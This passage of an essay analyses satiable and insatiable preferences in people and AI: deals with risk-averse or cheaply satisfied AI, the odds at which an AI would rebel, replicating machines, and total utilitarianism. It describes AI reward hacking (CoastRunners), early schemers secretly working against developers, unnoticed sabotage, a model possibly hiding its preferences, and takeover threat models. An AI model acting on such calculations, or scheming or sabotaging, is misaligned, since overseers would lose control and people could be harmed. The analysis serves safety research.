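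People will want to stay in touch with the rest of the world, which gives rivals a chance to manipulate them. They could cut themselves off, but they would miss arguments that might improve their thinking. Satiable people are particularly easy to talk out of their resources, because they lose little or nothing by giving up resources beyond their saturation point.

Christiano is particularly worried that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems like a good idea at the time. He considers this a bigger danger than people declining to compete, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose people have 99 units of resources and the AI has one. If the owners of nine tenths of people's units decline to compete, the AI has one of the 10.9 units still used to compete, or about 9%. If those owners give their units to the AI instead, it has about 90% of all the resources.

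Threats can also make satiable people give up resources. Suppose they hold 99 units, need only 50, and face an AI that will run a 10% risk of destroying everything unless they give it 49. By their own standards, they lose nothing by handing over the 49 units, but refusing would reduce their expected value by a tenth. People with linear values would refuse, because they would rather accept an expected loss of 9.9 units than a certain loss of 49. After the satiable people hand over the 49 units, they have nothing to spare when the next threat comes.

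Finally, people may be unwilling to do what winning requires. Dai's example is a plan that runs huge numbers of computer processes that can suffer. An unaligned AI might even choose such a plan because people with scruples couldn't match it. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear that this was possible. If it is, people would have to choose between their share of resources and their values, as Norwegians may have to with the companies their fund excludes.

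### Wei Dai's objection about short-term preferences

Many people care more about the next few decades than about the distant future. Christiano handles this by considering only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less about the long term will make up a smaller share of the total, so an AI that cares only about the long term gains a one-time advantage. For example, if people devote a tenth of their 99 units to the long term and the AI devotes its single unit, people still have 91% of the resources devoted to the long term.

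This works if people set the resources aside and leave them alone. If they withdraw a percentage every year, their share falls towards zero, as in the earlier model of two owners. Dai also points out that people's preferences may change inconsistently over time, so a plan to leave the resources alone might not last.

Dai's main objection is that even a single loss could be large if people would wish, after thinking harder, that they had cared more about the long term. He also sees a conflict between control and competitiveness. A corrigible AI system, one that lets people correct it or switch it off, has to respect what its users want now, including their mistakes. If a rival's plans are too complicated for those users to understand, Dai doubts that their system could match those plans while still deferring to them.

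Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the resulting company and its profits, rather than an instruction such as "start a car company". An AI system could follow the first instruction with plans as sophisticated as any rival's.

Dai answered that some of Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano said the narrow examples described AI systems used as a step in training, which are not meant to be more capable than their overseers. He said the AI that people end up using would serve what they would want on reflection. For instance, a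 user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, so the AI has to work out what they would think if they understood the situation.

This makes Christiano's proposal more competitive, but it gives the AI system more authority over its users. The system might keep accumulating resources after satiable people told it to stop, because it predicted that they would regret stopping. Dai raised a similar worry about a user who tries to switch the system off. Christiano replied that people might want to make AI systems accept correction in every case, even if they wouldn't prefer this on reflection. Satiable people would need that safeguard, because otherwise the AI system would decide when they had enough.

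### From "enough" to "as much as possible"

Cleo Nardo notes in *Stratified Utopia* that people with modest wants might give AI systems open-ended instructions such as "make me as much money as possible". The AI systems would then compete for distant galaxies on behalf of people who don't care about them. Christiano's suggested instruction, to acquire flexible influence, has no stopping point either. His plan protects satiable people by giving them AI agents that compete as insatiable agents do.

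An open-ended instruction can also expose a person to risks they would not take themselves. A satiable person would never repeatedly stake everything on favourable bets, as the linear agents did earlier, but an AI system told to maximise expected profit could do so on their behalf.

Telling the AI system to make sure that its owner always has enough also gives it no stopping point if every extra wall or guard makes a disaster slightly less likely. The owner could instead set an acceptable risk of disaster, such as one in a thousand each year, and tell the system to gather only what it needs to reach that level. This could still require a lot of resources if rivals kept getting stronger.

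People who give their AI systems careful instructions may also end up with a smaller share of resources than people who give careless ones. Suppose that 100 people start with one unit each. Ninety-nine tell their AI systems to keep what they have, and the other asks for as much as possible and earns 5% a year, compounded continuously. After a century, this person has 60% of the total. All 100 people might have identical satiable wants, so competition can favour insatiable agents even when no person has an insatiable value.

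### Machines that make more machines

Selection could also act on the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make consumer goods and new machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how much of its output is consumer goods and how much is new machines. Every machine installs a copy of its own software in the machines it builds.

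An efficient machine builds one replacement and uses the rest of its output to make goods for people. Suppose a software error produces a few machines that build slightly more than one copy of themselves. If buyers can't tell them from the others, they get the same electricity and multiply faster.

A simple formula shows where this leads. (Ely and Szentes use a more general one.) Let H be the number of machines and 4H/(1 + H) their total output. One machine produces 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most they can consume with any number of machines. Three machines produce 3 units, 50% more, but replacing the machines uses all 3, so people consume nothing.

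In the version where buyers know nothing about a machine's software, machines and electricity are worthless at this point. People still own all the firms and electricity, but they can't live on what these earn. Their consumption falls to zero whether or not their wants are satiable.

The economy can stay efficient if buyers understand every machine's software perfectly. The price of machines that make too many copies can then fall to zero, so firms have no reason to give them enough electricity to spread. But Ely and Szentes prove that this protection fails if buyers have even slightly imperfect information about what a machine has produced. The only stable outcome is then for machines to make only more machines.

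This happens because small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose a machine that makes 1 + d copies gains d in each generation and loses 20d² because buyers sometimes notice the difference. If d is 0.1, it gains 0.1 but loses 0.2, so it dies out. If d is 0.001, it gains 0.001 and loses only 0.00002, so it spreads. Better monitoring would increase the 20, but a small enough deviation would still spread.

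Ely and Szentes assume that people can always unplug the machines, which makes control easier, and that nobody can repair the software, which makes it harder. Developers today copy AI models from stored files and can compare each copy with the original. With d = 0.001, a faulty line would become only 2.7 times as common relative to the others in 1,000 generations, so occasionally reinstalling the original software would contain it. This defence would be much weaker if AI systems designed their own successors, because the successors would be meant to differ from the original.

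### Pursuing the score instead of the goal

AI systems have already pursued an easily checked goal at the expense of what their developers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained one to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The developers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they trained the system to maximize its score, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

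The developers could see the mistake by watching the boat. Someone who lets AI systems manage their fortune might see only a rising balance, which would look the same whether or not the systems would hand over the money when asked.

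## An AI that might be satisfied with a small share

An AI system that pursues its own aims would be less dangerous if a small share of the world's resources could almost fully satisfy it. People could offer it that share and keep most of the resources, and the AI would have little reason to risk losing its share by trying to take everything.

Suppose all the resources within reach total 10,000 units, or a hundred galaxies on the scale used earlier. People offer an AI 1% of these resources. The AI could instead rebel, which it believes would give it a 20% chance of getting everything and an 80% chance of getting nothing.

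| Value curve | Certain 1% | 20% chance of everything | Smallest certain share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Levelling off (k = 10) | 0.99995 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| Hard stop (s = 50) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The linear AI rebels because the gamble is worth twenty times as much to it as the offer. Both satiable AIs accept, and would have accepted much less. The AI with the levelling-off curve needs only about 2.2 units to prefer peace. It would need the same amount in a universe a million times larger, whereas the linear AI would still need a fifth of the total.

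A satiable AI can still be hard to satisfy. If the hard stop came at 5,000 units, the AI would value the 1% at only 0.02 and would rebel, as the linear AI does.

### The price of cooperation

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes that companies train AI systems to have satiable preferences about resources. If an unaligned AI valued resources linearly and had a 50% chance of taking over, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to persuade it not to try. The AI might not believe such a large offer, and if it did receive those resources, it could use them to seize the rest.

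Thornley and MacAskill want AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI might still want paperclips above all, but each further dollar would be worth less to it than the last. They recommend aiming for this curve, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

This is the levelling-off curve with α in place of 1/k. Suppose the AI thinks it has a probability p of succeeding if it rebels and a probability q of getting paid if it cooperates, and that it gets nothing otherwise. The payment x that makes it indifferent is

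x = (1/α) ln(q/(q − p))

The table uses α = 0.01, the paper's main example.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest sufficient offer in whole dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | $26 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 95% | 95% | None |

An AI that discounts the future at 10% a year would value $394 the same as about ten cents a day. This is true however rich the AI already is, so it doesn't become more willing to gamble as it accumulates wealth. But no payment is enough if the AI is at least as confident of winning as of getting paid. Past a few hundred dollars, convincing the AI that people will keep their word helps more than offering it more money.

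Forethought admits that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to an even chance of ruling the universe may seem silly, but a much weaker aversion to risk would also work. With α = 0.000001, an AI is almost risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, yet about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the third case. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for a superintelligence's work.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, it values cooperation at 0.50 and theft at 0.09. With α = 0.1, it values cooperation at 0.51 and theft at 0.63, so it steals.

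### Teaching caution to language models

Researchers have begun to test whether they can train such preferences. Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on worked answers to small bets and found that the resulting caution carried over in part to bets with astronomically large stakes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote short character descriptions, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained each model to behave as if it always had the description in front of it.

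In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the bet it chooses fails, it loses its $70,000. The second bet has an average gain of about $679,000, compared with $14,000 for the first. An AI with α = 0.01 should still choose the first, because both prizes are far beyond its saturation point, so only the risk of ruin matters.

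Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer task or replacing the percentages with words such as "likely". The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models then chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on example answers. Training on example answers worked as well or better for the Gemma models. Training the Gemma models to be cautious about money also made them cautious about computing time, but had less effect on choices about saving lives or about another person's money.

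The larger Gemma model became too cautious and refused even the favourable bets in questions that tested the exact degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. These choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a real chance to escape human control.

A reader commenting on *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen preference. The reader found it strange to expect that developers could control its attitude to risk but not whether it wanted paperclips. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is an easier target, because many degrees of it would make a deal possible and because developers can check whether a model chose the right bet much more easily than whether it has good values.

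### One insatiable goal among many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligent AI would be satisfied with a small share. They explain why in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface for oxygen, but a person who has enough oxygen doesn't stockpile more. But the same person may also want to improve the world without limit, and one insatiable want is enough to make their wants as a whole insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many strange preferences, and only one of them has to be insatiable for the AI to want the rest of the universe.

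*Instrumental Convergence?* gives some reason to doubt that an AI is likely to seek resources. It argues that if we knew nothing about an agent's desires and treated them as randomly selected, we should put the probability that it chooses to acquire resources at no more than 50%. But developers don't select an AI's desires at random, and a probability somewhat below 50% would still be alarming.

If an AI does have an insatiable part, whether it rebels depends on how strong that part is. Let the AI's satiable goals be worth 1 when fully met, and let R be the extra value it would get from its insatiable goal if it had everything. A certain 1% of the universe, which is enough to meet all the satiable goals, is worth 1 + 0.01R. A chance p of everything is worth p(1 + R). The AI rebels if

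R > (1 − p)/(p − 0.01)

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | R above which the AI rebels |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

An AI with a 20% chance of success would keep the deal unless its insatiable goal could be worth more than four times all its other goals together. With a 99.9% chance, it would break the deal even if that goal could be worth only about a thousandth as much as the others. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is close to right for the AI they have in mind, a superintelligence that would almost certainly win.

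R can also be large when the insatiable goal seems trivial. Suppose the AI values each galaxy only a billionth as much as meeting all its satiable goals. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, R is 20, and the AI would rebel even with a 20% chance of success. People could still prevent a rebellion by offering it more than 16% of the galaxies. While the AI had only the output of one power station, nobody could tell from its behaviour that it cared about galaxies.

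### Wanting to be certain

Even an AI with a single limited goal might never stop using resources. Bostrom imagined one that wants only to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion guide to his 2014 book, uses a version with ten. After the agent has apparently made ten, it can always do better by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping, so it might convert most available resources into equipment for checking. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI that wants one particular car to be red. It could spend energy confirming the colour and building defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

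But the desire for certainty levels off too. Suppose the agent that wants ten paperclips thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that it miscounted, and each unit it spends on checking halves the doubt. After x units, the probability that it has ten paperclips is

1 − 0.001 × 2^(−x)

The first check adds 0.0005 to this probability, and the tenth adds just under a millionth. If getting each unit carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing the paperclips, the agent would stop after nine checks. Such an agent is easy to deter, because it would never risk a war for the tenth check.

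The agent keeps taking resources if they are free and safe to take, since every check still helps a little. A deadline could remove this reason. If its goal were to have ten paperclips at noon, nothing it did after noon could change whether it had succeeded, though it might still check as much as it could before then.

Extra defences also bring diminishing gains if the danger stays constant. But if rivals keep growing, the AI may have to keep building defences, as states do.

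Making an AI lazy may not solve the problem either. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the easiest way for a lazy but very capable AI to do its work might be to build another AI that works harder. An AI with the levelling-off curve has a reason to prefer a safer method, because the new AI might endanger what the first one already has, but a hard-stop AI that expects to reach its saturation point either way has no such reason.

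### Why a contented AI might still harm people

People sometimes hope that a superintelligence would spare them because they use so little. This hope is partly justified even for an AI with linear values. If it already held 99% of everything, attacking people for the last 1% would be a bad bet unless its chance of losing everything was below 1%. If people held one galaxy out of 20 billion, a one in 20 billion chance of losing everything would be enough to deter it.

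That argument assumes that attacking is riskier than leaving people alone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the opposite could be true, because people might build a rival superintelligence. If the AI thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that people would build a rival that took everything, it would have a reason to attack first whenever an attack carried a smaller risk than that. This applies to a satiable AI as much as to a linear one.

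An AI could also kill people without treating them as enemies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how humans endanger chimpanzees, mostly by taking land and wood for other purposes. Even an AI that needed only a few solar systems would start on Earth, and using up Earth's resources would be the most direct way to reach other solar systems. It could spare people and still meet all its goals, but it would need a reason to do so.

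*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects AI to take nearly all the galaxies, argues that even slight goodwill towards people would lead AI systems to leave them enough to live well. Human beings probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very few resources and carried no risk, and AI systems trained on human writing might acquire a similar attitude.

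One commenter replied that leaving Earth its sunlight might take as small a share of an AI's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. Another answered that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough. In both comparisons, people depend on the AI's choices, including what sort of life it thinks is worth preserving.

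### Giving AI systems what they cheaply want

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026, proposes that developers look for wants that training has accidentally produced and satisfy those that take few resources. For example, an AI might want high scores for its work. If it doesn't care what happens to the scores afterwards, developers can give it high scores. They would stop if they caught the AI undermining their control.

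The post compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so societies try to let everyone get food honestly. An AI that is already getting nearly all it wants gains little by overthrowing its developers or helping their enemies, and has something to lose if it gets caught. It also has less reason to hide what it wants. Redwood Research hopes that keeping such bargains would make later AI systems more willing to cooperate.

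Developers would find the right payment by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjusting the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. An AI that wanted only cheap things would then have no reason to rebel unless its chance of success was greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it was 90% confident, it would need about an 89% chance of success, but if it was only 50% confident, a 50% chance would be enough.

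The post's author tried a simple version on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose either a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 if it did a task well, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one conversation it reluctantly chose the donation, and in another it refused to choose and denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The first answer reveals little, because the author had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble. The denial might be true, or the model might have learned that admitting to such preferences was unwelcome.

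The proposal doesn't cover ambitious wants, such as control over the AI models that a company uses, and may even make those wants more dangerous. In the post's example, an AI's unwanted motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, almost everything the AI still has to gain comes from its ambitious motives. The AI would probably avoid open rebellion, because it would lose what developers give it if it failed, but it might turn to sabotage that nobody was likely to notice.

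A satisfied AI might also work less hard, and training it to try harder could make it dissatisfied with the same payment. Redwood Research concedes that continued payment alone would probably not keep an AI vastly more powerful than humanity under human control.

### Deals with AI systems that can't yet win

Developers have to make a deal early, while the AI still has a substantial chance of losing. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Developers would pay such an AI to help make later, more powerful systems safe. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the case for trying this was extremely strong because some schemers might have bounded wants, so developers could pay them very little.

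Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal requires one party to want something and the other to know what it is. The AI must also believe that people will keep their side of the deal. Its developers control much of what it sees and can alter what it believes, so even a long record of kept promises might look to it like part of a test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, because these don't depend on distant promises.

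A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that paying cautious AI systems to cooperate would remove warning shots, failed rebellions that alert people to the danger. The first rebellion might then come from an AI that was sure to win. The reply was that a paid AI could reveal convincing evidence of its own bad intentions without doing any damage. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a critic expected people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence from an AI that had accepted a deal. The critic also doubted that companies would keep using an AI that had confessed. If so, the deal would reveal the danger but provide little of the safety work people had hoped for.

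### When a greedy AI would leave people something

An AI might restrain itself even if nothing could satisfy it. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own, to make paperclips. If the owners can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

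Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish and people can't escape. It can take everything now, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them lightly enough that they keep working. Let S be what it gets from taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year from the tax. If it gives next year's income a weight of δ relative to this year's, it prefers to tax when

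δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, let S be 100, T be 40 and s be 10. The AI then taxes if δ is at least two thirds. With δ = 0.9, the tax is worth 400 units in total and theft is worth 190. With δ = 0.5, the tax is worth 80 and theft is worth 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could keep copies of itself and live indefinitely.

If people can flee to a rival AI that takes less, their current AI loses later income when they leave, just as it does when they are discouraged. The same condition therefore determines whether that AI limits its theft.

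People do much worse under this arrangement than under an AI that they could punish. If they produced 100 units a year and the AI took 40, a community that needed only 50 would still have enough. But if people kept working when the AI took 70, it would have no reason to take less. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues only that it would feed and care for them if that made them more productive.

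His last case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which would leave it little worth stealing. The AI would then pay in advance for zinc people hadn't yet made, if it was patient enough and valued the zinc sufficiently more than ignoring people. In the model, the AI can't take its payment back once it has the zinc, although an AI this strong presumably could.

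Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI cares little about the future. But he assumes in every case that the AI wants something people produce. He defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some tasks to others. The AI might be better than people at making zinc but have more valuable uses for its time.

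Comparative advantage doesn't protect people if they occupy something more valuable to the AI than their work. Suppose people pay 40 units a year in tax, but machines on the same land could produce 90 for the AI. Then s is 90, and the AI gains by removing the people no matter how patient it is. Thompson suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does, if such an agreement were easy enough to define and enforce. They would need to offer the AI something worth more to it than their land.

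## Total utilitarianism as a human value without a saturation point

People can have insatiable values too, and some hold them for moral reasons. Total utilitarianism, the best-known aggregative moral view, holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being after subtracting suffering. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a population should keep growing past the point where average happiness is highest, as long as total happiness still rises. Shulman's Eudaimonians act on something like total utilitarianism.

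Total utilitarianism has no saturation point, because a second star system full of happy people adds as much to total well-being as the first. The lives don't have to be very good. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, have a total of two trillion. Total utilitarianism therefore ranks the larger population higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people reject total utilitarianism because of it.

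### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out what total utilitarianism implies about delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated human minds. Settling the supercluster a century later would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second of delay. If only biological people count, and each star could support ten billion of them, a second's delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

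People who aren't utilitarians can accept this argument, and so can those who think well-being includes more than pleasure, such as friendship, good character and the appreciation of beauty. It requires only that a person's welfare not count for less because many other people are happy or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks that even a view that only partly meets these conditions could lead to a similar conclusion.

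Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about speed. If galaxies remain usable for a billion years, each year of delay loses about a billionth of what is possible. Reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years. By Ord's estimate of how fast the reachable universe shrinks, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about fifty million years. According to a reference entry on *astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly, rather than by delay.

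### A utopia in one solar system

*Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. To a total utilitarian, a society that settled only one of them would achieve about one part in 10²² of the possible value, however well it used that system. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calculates that even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion.

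Both works describe what such a society might be like and call it common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Most people would probably say that this future had at least a large part of the value of the best possible one. A total utilitarian would think it better to have a 0.001% chance of the best possible future, with extinction otherwise, than to have common-sense utopia for certain. In principle, any chance above one in 10²² would be enough. (A person could hold this view about value and still think it wrong to take such gambles with other people's lives.)

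The rival view is that moral value has an upper bound. One version passes total well-being through a function that levels off:

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v₁ is the first person's well-being, v₂ the second's, and so on, and f always increases but never exceeds some maximum. If one common-sense utopia brings V close to this maximum, moral value is satiable and its saturation point is about one solar system. The bound also means that no prize is large enough to justify a gamble regardless of the odds, which avoids the problem with the St Petersburg game.

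### Happiness in distant places

On the bounded view, the value of a new happy life depends on how much happiness there already is. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that what we ought to do today surely doesn't depend on how happy ancient societies were, or on whether aliens are flourishing in other galaxies.

The paper also argues that if the universe already contains a great deal of well-being, the bounded view behaves almost like a linear one, because humanity can then change the total only slightly and a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Whether this happens depends on the curve. Suppose W solar systems in the universe are already as happy as common-sense utopia. Humanity can either have one such system for certain or gamble on filling all 10²², going extinct if it loses. The table gives the smallest chance of winning that would justify the gamble on two bounded curves, each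 of which gives a single happy system half the maximum value.

| Happy systems elsewhere | V = W/(W + 1) | V = 1 − 2^(−W) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²² | 50% |

The objection is correct on the first curve, because with enough happy aliens, a person with this bounded view would take the same gambles as a total utilitarian. On the second curve, distant populations reduce the value of everything humanity could achieve by the same factor, so they don't affect this choice. But with a million happy systems elsewhere, that factor would be so small that almost any other moral concern, such as keeping a promise, would outweigh all of humanity's future.

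A defender could instead say that only the difference humanity makes has an upper bound, so distant populations don't affect the evaluation. However, Forethought points out that such a view can prefer one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value.

### Suffering without a limit

It is harder to believe in a limit to how bad things can get than in a limit to how good they can get. Suppose all the solar system's resources supported beings in excruciating pain. Ten times as many of these beings would seem about ten times as bad, even if ten utopias don't seem ten times as good as one.

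*Beyond Existential Risk* tests this with a choice. A society is heading for such a hell, and could use a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. If badness grows in proportion to the number of victims, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper says below 10%, apparently by confusing the two outcomes.) If badness had a limit that the smaller hell had nearly reached, even a slight chance of a painless end would justify the risk.

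But if goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, the view may favour extinction. A utopia in one solar system would achieve most of the good possible, while 10²² systems full of torture would be about 10²² times as bad as one. If the chance of that outcome were more than about one in 10²², survival would be worse than extinction. The curve that worked best for distant populations, V = 1 − 2^(−W), does even worse here. Thirty systems, each as miserable as a common-sense utopia is happy, would have a value of about minus one billion, so a one in two billion chance of them would cancel the value of a utopia.

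Anyone who thinks value levels off must also decide how to combine good and bad. If the two level off separately, one star system full of misery among 10²² happy ones could halve the value of the whole. That is the same proportion as four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion of wealth. If bad is first subtracted from good and only the net total levels off, a million galaxies of misery and a million equally happy ones cancel out, and adding one utopia around one star would take the world from worthless to near the best possible. Forethought finds the first method more natural but thinks both have implausible results.

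Defenders of a saturation point can fairly reply that the linear view also has absurd results, since it implies that a 0.001% chance of the best future is better than a guaranteed utopia, but they have no equally good answer about suffering.

### A limit for each kind of experience

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by William MacAskill, tries to keep an upper bound while avoiding some of these problems. It proposes that the value of each kind of experience levels off as more of that kind is added. MacAskill compares the possible kinds to points on a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. A new experience brightens its own point and those nearby, but adds less light where the wheel is already bright. The value of the world is the total light from good experiences minus the total light from bad ones.

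Distant aliens would then reduce the value of human happiness only if their experiences were very similar to ours. This is an improvement, but in a large enough universe somebody has probably had every experience that humans are likely to have, so the old objection still applies. The draft also has the badness of suffering level off in the same way as the value of happiness, and concedes that this leads to conclusions about very bad worlds that are "hard to stomach".

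Someone who accepted this view wouldn't be content with one solar system, either. The view treats value as roughly linear until a large number of very similar experiences exist, and there might be an enormous number of different kinds of experience. They might have to fill many galaxies before reaching the saturation point.

### What people do with money they don't need

Few people are total utilitarians, but many may have a weak wish to do good alongside stronger wants for themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers what such people would do if they became extremely rich. Their preferences might be quasilinear:

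U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on themselves, and y is what they spend on moral ends. The first part levels off as x grows, while the second grows in proportion to y.

Suppose that Anna's personal wants follow the levelling-off curve f(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k), with k = $100,000 a year. Her moral wish is so weak that the first dollar she spends on herself matters 1,000 times as much to her as a dollar she gives away. For each further $100,000 she spends on herself, the value of the next dollar falls by a factor of about 2.7. It falls to the value of a dollar given away when

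x = k ln 1,000

which is about $691,000. She spends everything up to that amount on herself and gives away everything beyond it. The table compares her with Ben, who has the same personal wants and a moral wish 1,000 times weaker than hers.

| Yearly budget | Anna gives | Ben gives |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| $1 million | 31% | 0% |
| $10 million | 93% | 86% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 99.9% |
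| $100 billion | 99.999% | 99.999% |

Ben's wish is far weaker, but he spends only twice as much on himself as Anna does before he starts giving. At $100,000 a year, nobody could tell from their budgets that either had a moral wish. Forethought expects that people who make decisions about the distant future could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. If so, most of the resources in space would go to linear wishes, even if these wishes were weak and nearly everyone's personal wants were satiable.

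The result depends on how quickly personal wants level off. If the value Anna and Ben got from spending on themselves were logarithmic, Ben would spend 1,000 times as much on himself as Anna did before giving anything away. He would still give away nearly all of his wealth, but only once he was much richer.

### Whether rich people behave this way

According to Forethought, billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because a patient person with a linear moral wish might keep investing in order to give more later, as the saver in the economic model kept putting off spending. But many billionaires may have very large personal wants, or value wealth itself, as Carroll suggested.

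People might also give too little because they act separately. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on themselves at one dollar, and a dollar that anyone spends on such a good at one cent. Acting alone, each person keeps their dollar. If they all agree to give a dollar, each loses $1 of personal spending, but the $1,000 they give together is worth $10 to each of them. The share of resources that goes to moral ends may therefore depend on whether people can make and keep such agreements.

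### Linear wishes that are not moral

The quasilinear argument also applies to linear wishes that have nothing to do with morality. Someone might want galaxies as collector's items, or shrines to themselves on as many planets as possible. A religious person might want endless temples to their god. Two people might compete to own the most galaxy-sized works of art. A very rich person with any of these wishes could spend nearly everything on it, just as Anna does on doing good.

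A wish for one's own happiness could be linear too. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates didn't seem much happier than many people of modest means, which suggests that ordinary personal wants level off. He thought this might change if technology let people use resources to live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds. Someone who wanted 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years might never have anything left over for other people. A person with two linear wishes would spend everything on whichever gave more value per dollar, so a selfish wish that was only slightly stronger than a moral one would leave nothing for the moral one.

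Sincere moral wishes may also be mistaken. Two people might both want as much well-being as possible but disagree about whether it consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants. At present they would both support better health care, which serves either aim. With the resources of a galaxy, they might build very different things, and each might think the other had wasted nearly all of those resources.

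Some people have no linear wish, so for them w in the linear part g(y) = wy is zero at any level of wealth. How they use their surplus is as undetermined as it was for the owner with a hard stop.

### How many people would be linear

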